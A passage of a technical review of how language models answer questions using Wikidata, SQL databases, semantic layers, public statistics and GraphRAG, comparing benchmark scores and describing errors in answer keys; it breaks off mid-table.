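The researchers even helped two of the weaker systems. They gave WikiSP the correct entities, and they gave Think-on-Graph, which follows links outward from a starting entity, up to 20 entities taken from the correct answers.

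GPT-4o scored 3.9 when it had to write the query in a single attempt and 45.3 when it could explore Wikidata first. Most of the improvement therefore comes from access to the data, and each way of exploring it contributed. On the development questions, F1 fell from 46.4 to 36.4 without the action for opening items, to 29.4 without the property examples, and to 25.3 without search.

The agent scored an F1 of 45.3 but an exact match of 16.4% because it often returned part of the right table, or the right table with extra rows. A user can't see from the output which rows are missing.

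Liu and colleagues also examined 20 questions on which the agent had failed almost completely. In eight, it chose or used a property wrongly. In six, it could not write a sufficiently complicated query, such as one for people born in a particular month. It ran out of actions in three and added an unrequested condition in two, for example by assuming that anything published must be a book. The remaining failure involved date format. Twenty cases are too few to estimate precise shares, but none of the failures was attributed to entity linking, WikiSP's biggest problem. This makes sense, because the agent can search again when an item looks wrong.

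### Wikidata's own tools for models

Wikimedia Deutschland has since begun offering similar actions as a public service. *Wikidata MCP* (Saadé, 2025) describes a server that lets any compatible model search Wikidata, explore properties, retrieve an item's relations and run SPARQL queries. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. One stated aim is to reduce invented identifiers like the one in the University of Washington example.

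The server also draws on the vector database from the Wikidata Embedding Project. The database supported searches in English, French and Arabic when it launched in 2025, according to heise's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*. Its operators recommend using vector search to find the right entries and then querying the graph itself, which can do the ranking that a similarity search cannot.

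Wikimedia's *Wikidata MCP*, a session at the 2026 Wikimania conference, repeats the claim that such tools reduce hallucinations, and it too gives no measurement. The best evidence that such tools help is the SPINACH experiment, in which removing search nearly halved the agent's F1.

### Popular facts and long lists

GPT-4o's F1 of 4.0 from memory is not decisive evidence for the database, because Liu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4, without a database, had an exact match of 90.5% on WebQuestionsSP, the set from which WikiWebQuestions was made. At face value, that is 25 points better than WikiSP did on nearly the same questions.

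The two tests are too different to compare directly. WebQuestionsSP uses Freebase, a graph that has not been updated for a decade, and scoring rules can change results substantially. On the Wikidata version, GPT-3 answered 66.4% of the development questions correctly, or 92.9% if incomplete answers count as correct. A rule that accepts incomplete lists could therefore explain much of a score like 90.5%.

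Liu and colleagues attribute the low score on their own questions to "long-tail knowledge", meaning facts about obscure things, but this explains only part of it. In their development set, a quarter of the entities had English Wikipedia pages with 44 views a year or fewer, but half had pages with more than 130,000. Norway is not obscure, and most teachers' dates of birth are not hard to store. The Norwegian question is too hard for a model to answer from memory because it calls for a complete table, with several columns and a row for every teacher in Wikidata.

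The test therefore can't separate the effect of rare facts from the effect of long answers. Newer models can recall many more obscure facts than GPT-4o could, which should improve their answers from memory when the answer has only a few rows. It should help much less when the answer has hundreds. A correct query returns every matching row in the database, however many there are. But for a single fact about a famous person, the database added little even in 2023.

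### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The most useful recent comparison is by Walter and Bast (2026), in *GRISP*, who ran or rescored several systems with one metric. These are F1 scores:

| System | WikiWebQuestions | QALD-7 | QALD-10 | SPINACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP, GPT-4.1 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 43.9 |
| GRASP, Qwen2.5 72B | 68.4 | 70.5 | 60.0 | 28.9 |
| GRISP, Qwen2.5 7B | 80.4 | 45.3 | 38.9 | 33.9 |
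| WikiSP, Qwen2.5 7B | 72.6 | 41.2 | 28.7 | 26.7 |

(The WikiSP scores are for the full test sets and the others for samples of some of them, so differences of a point or so mean nothing.)

GRASP is an agent much like SPINACH, with no training on the test's subject matter. GRISP uses a small fine-tuned model and limits its choices more tightly. For "Where was the director of Pulp Fiction born?", the model first writes a query with plain words as placeholders. The software then replaces the placeholders one at a time, letting the model choose only from candidates that fit the graph. Once the model has chosen the film, for instance, the candidates for "director" are limited to properties that the film has. If a choice leads to a dead end, the software goes back and tries another.

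Training helps most when the test questions resemble the training questions. On WikiWebQuestions, the 7-billion-parameter GRISP beat GRASP running on GPT-4.1 and took 4 seconds per question, compared with 21 for GRASP. On the two QALD sets, which have little or no matching training data, GRISP scored more than 30 points lower than GRASP.

WikiSP's result on the forum questions supports the same conclusion. It scored 7.1 on them in 2024. It scored 26.7 after Walter and Bast gave it a newer base model and trained it on their dataset from *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (2026), which pairs cleaned-up queries from real users with questions that an agent wrote for them. The original training questions had not prepared it for what Wikidata's users want to know.

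Progress on the forum questions has otherwise been slow. In *GRASP*, Walter and Bast (2025) rescored the SPINACH agent's original answers under their own conditions and got an F1 of 39.2. GRASP with GPT-4.1 reached 40.8, or 42.6 when a second call to the model reviewed each answer. GPT-4.1 often made up a property instead of searching for one, even after its queries had failed.

The agent's design is no substitute for a strong model. When Zhang and Tsuda (2026), in *SAGA*, ran the SPINACH agent on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, its F1 on the forum questions was only 17.0, and about half its queries returned nothing. On two QALD sets they sorted 111 failures by cause:

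- In 37%, the agent had used a property that doesn't fit the type of thing in question, such as one for biological species on a human being.
- In 33%, it had the wrong entity.
- In 30%, the parts were right but the query was badly constructed.

Zhang and Tsuda's own system, SAGA, hides properties that conflict with an item's type before the model sees them. On QALD-7, SAGA scored 64.9 and the SPINACH agent scored 44.6 with the same model, but SAGA scored only 20.6 on the forum questions. The filter hid 38% of the properties that the correct queries needed, because Wikidata's type declarations are often too strict or follow a different branch of the class hierarchy. When the researchers withheld all the type declarations, SAGA's average score on four test sets fell by only 2.5 points, so most of its advantage must come from other parts of the system.

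None of these works tested a model stronger than GPT-4.1 on the forum questions, so the best achievable score in late 2026 is unknown. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, has been tested on other graphs. One result comes from the TEXT2SPARQL challenge of May 2026, which had eight entries. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) is the winning team's account. Their system scored an F1 of 72 on 50 English questions about DBpedia and 78 on the Spanish versions. On a small corporate graph, it scored 85 in English and 81 in German. The best rival scored between 49 and 64.

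The winning system finds similar questions with known queries, puts them in the prompt with a description of the graph, and has the model write the query without exploring the graph. All the model calls for the challenge cost less than $3 in total, whereas the SPINACH agent cost about 12.5 cents per question. However, the method needs good examples, and the graphs in the challenge were easier to query than Wikidata. DBpedia uses readable names, and the corporate graph had only 13 classes and 30 properties.

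GPT-5.2 did worse when it had to work out where the data was. In *Agentic SPARQL*, Dobriy, Bauer and colleagues (2026) split each of 19 datasets across several databases and let the model query them through an MCP server. Between 97% and 98% of its queries ran without a syntax error, but it answered only 42–45% of the questions correctly, so the fact that a query runs is weak evidence that it matches what the user meant. The model ran at its lowest reasoning setting and could probably do better at a higher one.

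More recent models have done very well on at least one specialized graph. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 95.6% on machine-generated questions about UniProt, a protein database. In 2025, GPT-4.1 had an F1 of about 21 on the examples from UniProt's website. The questions differ, so the scores don't measure progress directly, but the gap is a reason not to treat the 2025 Wikidata scores as current limits.

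### How far to trust the scores

Two systems with the same published F1 may differ greatly in quality, because F1 can be defined in different ways. Walter and Bast reran GraphWalker, a 2026 system, on 200 questions from WebQuestionsSP. It scored 89.1 under its developers' definition, which credits the best word overlap between any predicted answer and any correct one. The same output scored 42.2 under a stricter definition, which compares the full sets of answers.

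Reference queries can distort results just as badly. Fitch examined a set of 1,000 questions about DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, and found that 723 of the reference queries limited the number of rows, usually to ten, without sorting them. The database could return any matching rows up to that limit, and a system that returned the full correct list lost points for every row outside that arbitrary selection. Another 122 queries just returned the name or address that was already in the question. Fitch's system scored an F1 of 17.5 on the original set and 79.0 on a repaired one. Some of the increase came from clearer questions, because Fitch also had a model rewrite them and added identifiers to many of them to specify the entity.

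QAWiki (2026) attempts to provide a better test for Wikidata, with questions and queries that volunteers can correct. NFDI4DS's *WikiKGQA at ISWC2026* (2026) announced WikiKGQA, a challenge based on QAWiki, for that year's International Semantic Web Conference. GRISP had an F1 of 47.9 on an earlier version of QAWiki.

These tests contain almost only questions that Wikidata can answer, a more basic limit that better reference queries won't fix. Xu and colleagues dropped questions about countries' trade partners because Wikidata lacked the data. Liu and colleagues kept only forum discussions that ended in a query with results. They also told their agent that every question "is guaranteed to have an answer in Wikidata" and that it should continue until it found one.

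Real users have no such guarantee, since Wikidata has many gaps. Those instructions encourage an agent to loosen its query until something comes back, which amounts to guessing. GRASP at least has an action for giving up and explaining why no query would work. But its published F1 scores leave out questions with an empty reference answer, so they don't show whether it gives up at the right time.

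## Does querying work on companies' and governments' own databases?

To answer questions about a company's own records, a model usually has to turn each question into a query on a relational database, a task researchers call *text-to-SQL*. The best systems of 2026 return the expected result for 80–94% of the questions on the two main public tests. Those scores are hard to interpret because auditors have found errors in more than half of the test items they checked.

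### From a question to SQL

The model first needs the schema, which lists the tables, their columns and the links between them. A small schema fits in the prompt, but a large company's systems can have millions of columns, according to *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines. Many systems therefore first select the tables and columns that look relevant. The model then writes a query and runs it. If the database returns an error, for instance because a column doesn't exist, the model reads the error and tries again. Some systems write several queries and choose one whose result matches most of the others.

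Error messages help only with queries that fail to run. Suppose a bookshop manager asks how much Ana spends per order on average, and the database holds these purchases of hers:

| Order | Item | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Atlas | $10 |
| 1 | Novel | $20 |
| 2 | Cookbook | $30 |

The model writes:

```
SELECT AVG(items.price)
FROM orders JOIN items ON orders.order_id = items.order_id
WHERE orders.customer = 'Ana'
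```

The database returns $20, the average price of an item. The right answer is $30, because Ana placed two orders of $30 each. A correct query would total each order before averaging. The manager gets no warning that the $20 figure is wrong, and it looks plausible.

The example is adapted from a real one in the Thinking Machines post, where the wrong query returned the right number because every order in the test database happened to contain a single item. A grader that compared only the results marked the query correct.

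### Scores on BIRD and Spider 2.0

BIRD is the benchmark with the most leaderboard entries. It has more than 12,000 questions about 95 databases, many with messy real-world values, and counts a query as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query. The early scores and the human score below come from BIRD's paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, and the 2026 scores come from The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*.

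| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | GPT-4 | 54.9% |
| July 2024 | Distillery with GPT-4o | 71.8% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 70.9% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | about 72.8% |
| June 2026 | Gemini-SQL2 | 80.0% |
| | Data engineers and database students | 93.0% |

Thinking Machines puts the top of the leaderboard slightly higher, at 82%.

BIRD also makes the task easier than it is at work, because most entries receive a hint with each question, such as which column and code identify an account owner. In May 2024 an IBM system scored 67.9% with the hints and 57.1% without them. Models sometimes ignore the information they are given, which caused 24% of failures in a pilot analysis by Thinking Machines. One hint defined "sodium-free" as zero sodium, but the model's query counted every recipe with less than 5, presumably because it had learned that threshold in training.

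Spider 2.0 is closer to business use. In its Snowflake version, named after the data platform, databases average 812 columns. When the benchmark came out in late 2024, an agent using OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the tasks. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score on the Snowflake version had reached 94.15% by February 2026. That score came from QUVI, a system running on Gemini 3 Pro. Two of the paper's four authors work for DAQUV, the company that appears to have developed QUVI.

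The same agent did less well in the paper's own experiments on another version of the benchmark. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning switched off, it solved 80.0% of the tasks on SQLite databases and 64.8% on Google's BigQuery. Between any two runs, its answers to about a fifth of the tasks changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so a user who asks the same question twice may get two different answers.

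Newer models still make many mistakes on less familiar kinds of SQL. *FlinkEval* (November 2026) tests queries over streams of incoming data. Four commercial models passed 65–80% of the questions, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 tied for first. A judge graded the queries, and in some categories a query could pass without evidence that it ran successfully.

Public benchmarks may also be a poor guide to how well models query a given company's data. The starkest example is BEAVER, a 2024 benchmark built from the query logs of private data warehouses. *Never the Number* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf models scored near zero on it, and that telling them the right tables and columns raised the best score only to the low single digits, though those models are now old. *EntSQL* (2026) tested newer models on questions that depend on long company documents. Wrong filters caused 54.6% of the failures,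 and another 14.4% came from the wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period or business unit. The models could usually write valid SQL but did not know, or did not apply, the company's own rules about what to count.

### Errors in the answer keys

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked the reference answers in two benchmarks. An agent based on OpenAI's o3 tested each reference query against the database and wrote a report, and SQL experts then decided whether the item contained an error. They found errors in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) in BIRD's Mini-Dev set, and in 76 of the 121 items (62.8%) with public reference queries in the Snowflake version of Spider 2.0.

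Many of these are the same silent errors that models make. In one BIRD item, the question asks about grades 1 through 12, but the reference query uses enrollment from kindergarten up. Another sorts lap times as text to find the slowest, which can put them in the wrong order. A Spider item swaps latitude and longitude, so it looks up weather for the wrong place. In both benchmarks, about 58% of the faulty items involved a misunderstanding of the data or the schema.

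The flagged errors include questions that have two reasonable readings or don't specify which columns to return, as well as wrong reference queries. In the fully corrected version of Mini-Dev, the auditors changed 26.5% of the reference queries.

The errors are frequent enough to reorder the leaderboard. Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD items, 48 of which needed changes, and reran 16 open-source systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the system in second place fell to eleventh. The old and new rankings correlated at only 0.32, which could be chance with only 16 systems.

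The audit used Spider's labels from August 2025, and the benchmark's team updated its reference queries that October. QUVI scored 94% after the update. If most of the reference answers had still been wrong, QUVI would have had to reproduce their mistakes to score that high, so the update probably fixed many of them. Nobody has published an error rate for the new labels.

Wrong labels also harm training. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) had experts check about 2,500 of BIRD's training items, and 61% needed correction. A model trained on the corrected items scored 11–16 percentage points higher on several tests than a copy trained on the originals.

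They also found that comparing results rewards some wrong queries. In a pilot run, 32.8% of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the reference query, meaning the two would give different results on some other data. Ana's orders are an example. The finding applies to benchmark scores too, since most come from the same comparison. A system's score can therefore be too low because of faulty labels or too high because the test database is small.

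After Zhu and Choi penalized such false matches, their best model reached 93.0% on a version of Mini-Dev with corrected reference queries, choosing among 16 attempts per question. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 score in the mid-80s, according to Thinking Machines, which sells the training service the project used. The post describes the 93.0% result as human-level accuracy, but the comparison is only approximate because the human score of 92.96% comes from BIRD's hidden test set, which has different questions and uncorrected labels.

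### Can a model detect a silently wrong query?

*NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined 667 BIRD questions that an older system, CodeS, got wrong. In 658 cases the query was valid SQL with the wrong meaning, so an error message could have helped with only the other nine.

The researchers then tested whether other models could catch such queries. They collected 2,018 queries that three systems had written for BIRD questions, about half correct, and gave six models from the GPT-4o generation each query with its question and the schema. The models judged 75% of the queries correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o caught 85% of the wrong queries but also flagged 31.5% of the correct ones as wrong.

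How useful such a checker is depends on how often the original system is right. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and GPT-4o reviews every query:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (80) | 25 | 55 |
| Wrong answers (20) | 17 | 3 |

The answers that pass are 95% correct, up from 80%, but the user gets only 58 of 100 answers, and most of the 42 flagged ones were right. This could suit an auditor but not someone browsing sales figures. The calculation also assumes that errors are as easy to spot as those in the benchmark, and stronger systems probably make subtler ones.

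The six models were also poor at identifying what was wrong. They never recognized when a query used the wrong type of join, which can silently drop rows, such as those for students who have taken no courses. They recognized at most 7% of the errors in removing duplicates.

Results for o3, a somewhat newer model, vary widely. In the Mini-Dev audit, the o3 agent found 86% of the errors that an earlier human audit had reported. In the audit of the training data, it found only 24.5% of the errors that human experts flagged, though 90.6% of its flags were correct. The share of errors a model catches evidently depends on how thoroughly the humans checked. None of these studies tested models from late 2026, which may well do better.

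### Did a knowledge graph triple GPT-4's accuracy?

Companies that sell knowledge graphs often cite *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023). Its experiment used 43 questions and 13 tables from a standard insurance schema, filled with a few rows of sample data. Some questions required only a simple list of claims, while others required calculations across many tables, such as the total loss on each policy.

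GPT-4 answered each question in two ways. In one, the prompt contained the SQL schema and asked for an SQL query. In the other, it contained an ontology of the insurance business and asked for a SPARQL query, which software translated into SQL and ran on the same tables. The model had one attempt, with no examples and no chance to explore the data. The researchers repeated the questions over several weeks and averaged the results:

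| Questions | SQL | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| All 43 | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Simple, few tables | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| Complex, few tables | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| Simple, many tables | 0% | 35.7% |
| Complex, many tables | 0% | 38.5% |

All three authors worked at data.world, a company whose platform hosted the data and supplied the knowledge-graph layer. They published the questions, data and reference queries, so others could check the result.

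The main weakness is that the two prompts did not contain the same information. When a question asked for claim numbers, for instance, GPT-4's SQL returned the column `Claim_Identifier`, an internal ID, but the business's claim number was in `company_claim_number`. The ontology described the business's concepts and how they connect, while the SQL schema left GPT-4 to infer them from table and column names. Sequeda and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome could seem predictable for this reason, and conclude that companies should invest in context. But their experiment doesn't show that the context has to be a graph. Testing that would require adding the same descriptions to the SQL prompt. (Later work added a rule-based check on the queries, which Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, cite as reportedly raising accuracy.)

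Fitch and Kurtz (2026), in *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata*, came closer to a fair test of graph against SQL querying, using records of brain scans at a German research institute. They designed an ontology with readable names and comments, built a graph from it, and had software convert both into SQL tables with the same names, comments and data. They tested open models with up to 35 billion parameters, and the best setup answered all 21 questions through the graph and 12 through SQL.

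This result doesn't show that graphs are better in general, because the team had refined the ontology by rerunning its test questions and fixing whatever failed, while the SQL tables came from an automatic conversion. Fitch and Kurtz say a schema designed by hand would probably narrow the gap, and they cite another study in which SQL did better. The wording of names, labels and comments mattered more than the choice of query language. Without comments and labels, the best graph score fell from 100% to 81%. When generic identifiers replaced the readable names, it fell to 19% or less.

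### What a semantic layer adds

Many companies put their definitions in a *semantic layer*, a business vocabulary on top of the database, instead of a full knowledge graph. Someone defines once what "revenue" or "active customer" means, which tables it comes from and how those tables join. The model then selects a metric and a breakdown, such as revenue by month, and software compiles that selection into SQL.

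In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) tested this approach on 11 of the Sequeda questions, running each one 20 times. They work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer.

| | SQL | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 32.7% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2026 | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 2026 | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with three extra tables | 90.0% | 98.2% |
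| GPT-5.3 Codex, with three extra tables | 84.1% | 100% |

The 72.7% score is eight correct answers out of 11. The 2026 models got those eight right every time, but the layer could not express the other three questions because they required too many joins. GPT-5.3 Codex answered all three correctly by writing SQL directly. The team then had a model create three extra tables that joined some of the original tables in advance, which raised both methods' scores by about 20–27 percentage points.

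The gap between the two methods is thus narrower than it was with GPT-4 in 2023. Ganz and Perigaud report that they also fail differently: direct SQL produces a plausible wrong number, while the layer returns an error message when a question is outside its scope. This abstention matters for figures that go to an auditor. But their claim that the layer never silently returns wrong data is too strong, because the software guarantees the query only if the model chooses the right metric. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 87% on the questions that the layer could express, and the post doesn't explain the remaining errors.

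The eleven questions in dbt's benchmark can no longer separate good systems. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports that a rival product scored 220 out of 220 without any modeling by hand. Another vendor, Cube, has a larger test called *semantic-layer-benchmark*, with 100 questions about a retail business. Adding four kilobytes of handwritten notes on business terms and metrics to the prompt raised the accuracy of three 2026 models by 17–23 percentage points. The models still wrote the SQL themselves, so the improvement came from the notes and not from a compiler.

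Khoeurn and colleagues separated the two effects directly. QUVI's compiler does two jobs: it writes SQL, and in doing so it reveals which physical table and column each business term refers to. The researchers replaced it with a simple lookup that gave the same information but wrote no SQL. In a third setup they removed both, so the model had to guess the names. They also tested copies of the SQLite databases in which every table and column had a meaningless code for a name. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the results were:

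| Databases | Compiler | Lookup only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 80.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| BigQuery | 64.8% | 83.1% | 58.2% |
| SQLite with coded names | 79.0% | 87.4% | 22.2% |

The lookup did better than the compiler in all eight combinations of model and database tested, and significantly better in six. The compiler could join only neighboring tables, and 67 of the 436 predefined metrics on BigQuery didn't work. The model usually spent several steps on the compiler, then wrote the final query itself. An improved compiler might do better, but a strong model seems to benefit mostly from learning what the columns mean. Two authors work for DAQUV, so the finding that the compiler lowered accuracy runs against their commercial interest.

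The most cautious design doesn't let the model write queries. *Never the Number* adopted a fixed pool of query templates in 2021, and its developers still defend the choice. An expert selects the tables and filters once for each type of question, so the model can't get them wrong. The model can still choose the wrong template, and a question that fits no template goes unanswered.

### Public statistics

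Governments publish many of their figures, but in separate tables with different codes and formats. Data Commons, a Google project, combines statistics from census bureaus, health agencies and bodies such as the United Nations into one knowledge graph. This gives a model one place to look up figures such as unemployment in a county or life expectancy in a country.

In September 2024 Google released DataGemma, a pair of experimental models that used Data Commons in different ways. Google trained one to add a short question in plain English to each statistic it wrote, asking for that figure. Software sent the question to Data Commons and displayed the official number next to the model's own. The other model started by writing its questions, and the software fetched whole tables for a separate model to use in the answer.

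In Google's test of the interleaved method on 101 questions, the models' own figures were right 5–17% of the time, depending on the model, while those from Data Commons were right about 58% of the time. Data Commons was still far from reliable because a correct figure is the wrong answer if it belongs to a different statistic. For example, the software might match a question about the unemployment rate to the number of unemployed people and, as with a bad SQL query, return the wrong result without any warning.

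DataGemma's models are now two years old, and its approach required special training. In September 2025 Google opened an MCP server for Data Commons, similar to Wikidata's, that lets a model search for a statistic and retrieve its values. The model can read the name of the statistic it finds and search again if that statistic doesn't fit the question.

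## Does a knowledge graph beat plain text as a source?

A model that needs an outside fact can often get it from ordinary documents, and a text index costs far less to build than a knowledge graph. A fair test of a graph therefore compares it with retrieved text, not just with a model's memory. In such tests, text search does about as well as graph search on questions that need a single fact, and sometimes better. Graph search does better on many questions that combine facts from several documents, and the most accurate systems use the graph only to choose which passages the model reads.

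### Three ways to use a graph without writing a query

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash) gives the example of asking for the capital of the country where Albert Einstein was born. In Wikidata, the answer is three links from Einstein: he was born in Ulm, Ulm is in Germany, and Germany's capital is Berlin. Researchers call each link a *hop* and a question that needs several of them a *multi-hop* question.

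The simplest method retrieves triples near the entities named in the question. Software finds the entry for Einstein, ranks its triples by how closely they match the question, and pastes the best ones into the prompt. These would probably include his birthplace, but they would not include the capital of Germany, because that triple belongs to a different entry. Widening the search to everything within three links retrieves that triple and many others, since a country has links to so many people, towns and companies.

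Another method, Think-on-Graph (2024), has the model start at the named entity and choose the most promising links to follow. After each step the model judges whether it has enough facts to answer, and if not, it goes one link further. This suits the Einstein question. But as Liu and colleagues point out, it can't handle "What is the tallest mountain?" or "Which actors graduated from Harvard?", because the model would have to visit every mountain or every graduate, and it considers only a small part of the graph. This limit helps explain why Think-on-Graph did so badly on the Wikidata forum questions, many of which ask for long lists.

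GraphRAG, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, builds its own knowledge graph from plain text. A language model reads a collection of documents in short chunks and lists the entities and relationships in each. Software merges these into one graph and groups closely connected entities into communities, and a model summarizes each community. Local search starts from entities that match the question and collects their neighbors, their relationships and the most detailed summaries. Global search uses only the broad summaries, which suits questions about the main themes of the whole collection. Neither method can count reliably, because each gives the model only a selection of the material, and the graph contains only what the first model extracted.

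| Method | Suited to | Poorly suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby triples | One fact about a named entity | Facts several links away, counts, superlatives |
| Walking the graph | Chains of a few links | Long lists, counts, superlatives |
| GraphRAG, local search | Connections between documents | Exact counts, details the extraction missed |
| GraphRAG, global search | Themes of a whole collection | Specific facts |
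| For comparison: a generated query | Counts, superlatives, complete lists | Anything the graph doesn't record |

### What happens when triples replace the text

Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, compared text search with several graph methods. Every method used the same documents, cut into chunks of about 256 tokens, and the same answering model, Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini built the graphs. One graph method, HippoRAG2, uses its graph as an index. It finds the entities relevant to the question, follows their links and gives the model the original passages.

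The questions came from three datasets. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, which a single passage can usually answer. Answering HotpotQA questions requires combining facts from different Wikipedia articles, and MultiHop-RAG questions require facts from several news stories.

| What the model receives | Natural Questions (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | MultiHop-RAG (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
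| Text passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0% |
| Extracted triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2% |
| Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4% |
| HippoRAG2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3% |

Replacing text with triples lowered scores by 26 to 35 points, mostly because the triples left out the answer. On Natural Questions, the retrieved text contained the correct answer for 87% of questions, while the retrieved triples contained it for 32%. About a third of the answers had no entry in the extracted graph. A curated graph such as Wikidata has different gaps, so these scores don't carry over to it, but they suggest that discarding documents after converting them into triples is risky.

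On average, local GraphRAG and HippoRAG2 did slightly worse than plain text search on single facts and 2 to 3 points better on multi-hop questions. The differences were larger on some types of question. On MultiHop-RAG questions about the timing of events, local GraphRAG was right 51% of the time and text search 31%. On questions the documents could not answer, where the model should have said it lacked the information, text search was right 96% of the time, local GraphRAG 80% and global GraphRAG only 19%. Global GraphRAG's broad summaries apparently gave the model enough related material to invent an answer.

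Part of GraphRAG's advantage came from retrieving more material. Its prompts for MultiHop-RAG contained an average of 9,770 tokens of retrieved material, compared with 3,631 for text search. When Han and colleagues had text search retrieve about as much in a test with the larger Llama 3.1 70B, text search's accuracy rose from 65.8% to 71.0%, close to GraphRAG's 71.2%. GraphRAG was still 5 points better on questions about timing but 4 points worse on questions that require an inference from the evidence.

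A better graph can restore GraphRAG's lead. When GPT-4o built the graph instead of GPT-4o-mini, GraphRAG's accuracy rose to 75.1% with the 70-billion-parameter model but didn't improve with the 8-billion-parameter model. Combining passages from both kinds of search also gave higher accuracy than either one alone, though this again gave the model more text.

The early case for GraphRAG rested partly on summaries, which a language model judged without a reference answer. Han and colleagues found that such judgments depend heavily on the order of the two candidates. On one set of meeting transcripts, GPT-4o rated the local GraphRAG summary more comprehensive 97% of the time when it came first and 12% of the time when it came second. Averaged over both orders, global GraphRAG won clearly on diversity and lost clearly on comprehensiveness. (The questions were about particular people and events,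 which is harder on global search than the broad questions Microsoft designed it for.)

### Why links help, and how they add noise

A text search for "What is the capital of the country where Einstein was born?" may rank a passage naming Germany's capital too low to reach the prompt, because the passage is unlikely to mention Einstein. A graph can lead to that passage by linking Einstein to Ulm and Ulm to Germany. But the same links lead to every other passage about Germany, and the model then has to ignore most of them.

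Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested both effects in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, using a collection of old novels and a collection of medical guidelines. The tasks ranged from looking up a fact to retelling a scene as a newspaper article. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and the scores below measure how well each answer agrees with a reference answer in meaning and in facts.

| Task | Collection | Text search | HippoRAG2 | Microsoft's GraphRAG |
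|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | Novels | 60.9 | 60.1 | 49.3 |
| | Medical | 64.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 |
| Multi-step reasoning | Novels | 42.9 | 53.4 | 50.9 |
| | Medical | 58.6 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| Summary | Novels | 51.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
| | Medical | 65.8 | 63.1 | 41.9 |
| Creative writing | Novels | 38.3 | 48.3 | 39.1 |
| | Medical | 60.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 |

HippoRAG2 matched text search on factual questions and scored higher on reasoning questions, by 10 points for the novels and 3 for the medical guidelines. Microsoft's GraphRAG scored lower than text search on every medical task. The test may favor graphs because the researchers generated its questions from entities and relationships they had first extracted from the text.

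An older version of HippoRAG shows how irrelevant material can cancel the benefit of links. On the reasoning questions about novels, it retrieved 88% of the evidence needed for a correct answer, compared with 64% for text search, but its answers scored lower, at 38.5 against 42.9. The material it retrieved was much less relevant on average, and this confused the model. HippoRAG2 retrieved only 70% of the evidence, but its material was as relevant as that from text search, and its answers were the best.

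*LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem for several graph methods on the medical collection. The material these methods retrieved scored between 36.86% and 54.61% for relevance, while plain text search scored 62.87%. This measure is somewhat unfair to graphs because it compares the retrieved material with the wording of the question. A passage about Germany's capital would get a low score for the Einstein question even though it supplies the answer. But the noise did affect the answers. LightRAG and HippoRAG, two of the graph methods, were 6 to 7 points less accurate than text search on the same collection.

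Zhuang and colleagues blame errors in the extracted relationships. An extraction model may turn a sentence saying that Einstein did *not* win the Nobel Prize for relativity into the triple (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity). Extraction also works on one passage at a time, so nothing reconciles the triples from different passages. For example, the triples may list language processing and unsupervised learning as parallel branches of AI, although unsupervised learning is a technique used in the field of language processing.

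Their own system, LinearRAG, therefore records only which names appear in which sentences and passages, not how the names are related. It starts from the names in a question and looks for sentences that mention them and resemble the question. Other names in those sentences become new starting points, and names with weak scores drop out. A version of PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, then finds the passages best connected to the remaining names. GPT-4o-mini reads the top five passages and answers.

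GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers in the table below. 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue are two more sets of multi-hop questions. The indexing times are for 2WikiMultiHopQA.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Medical | Indexing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
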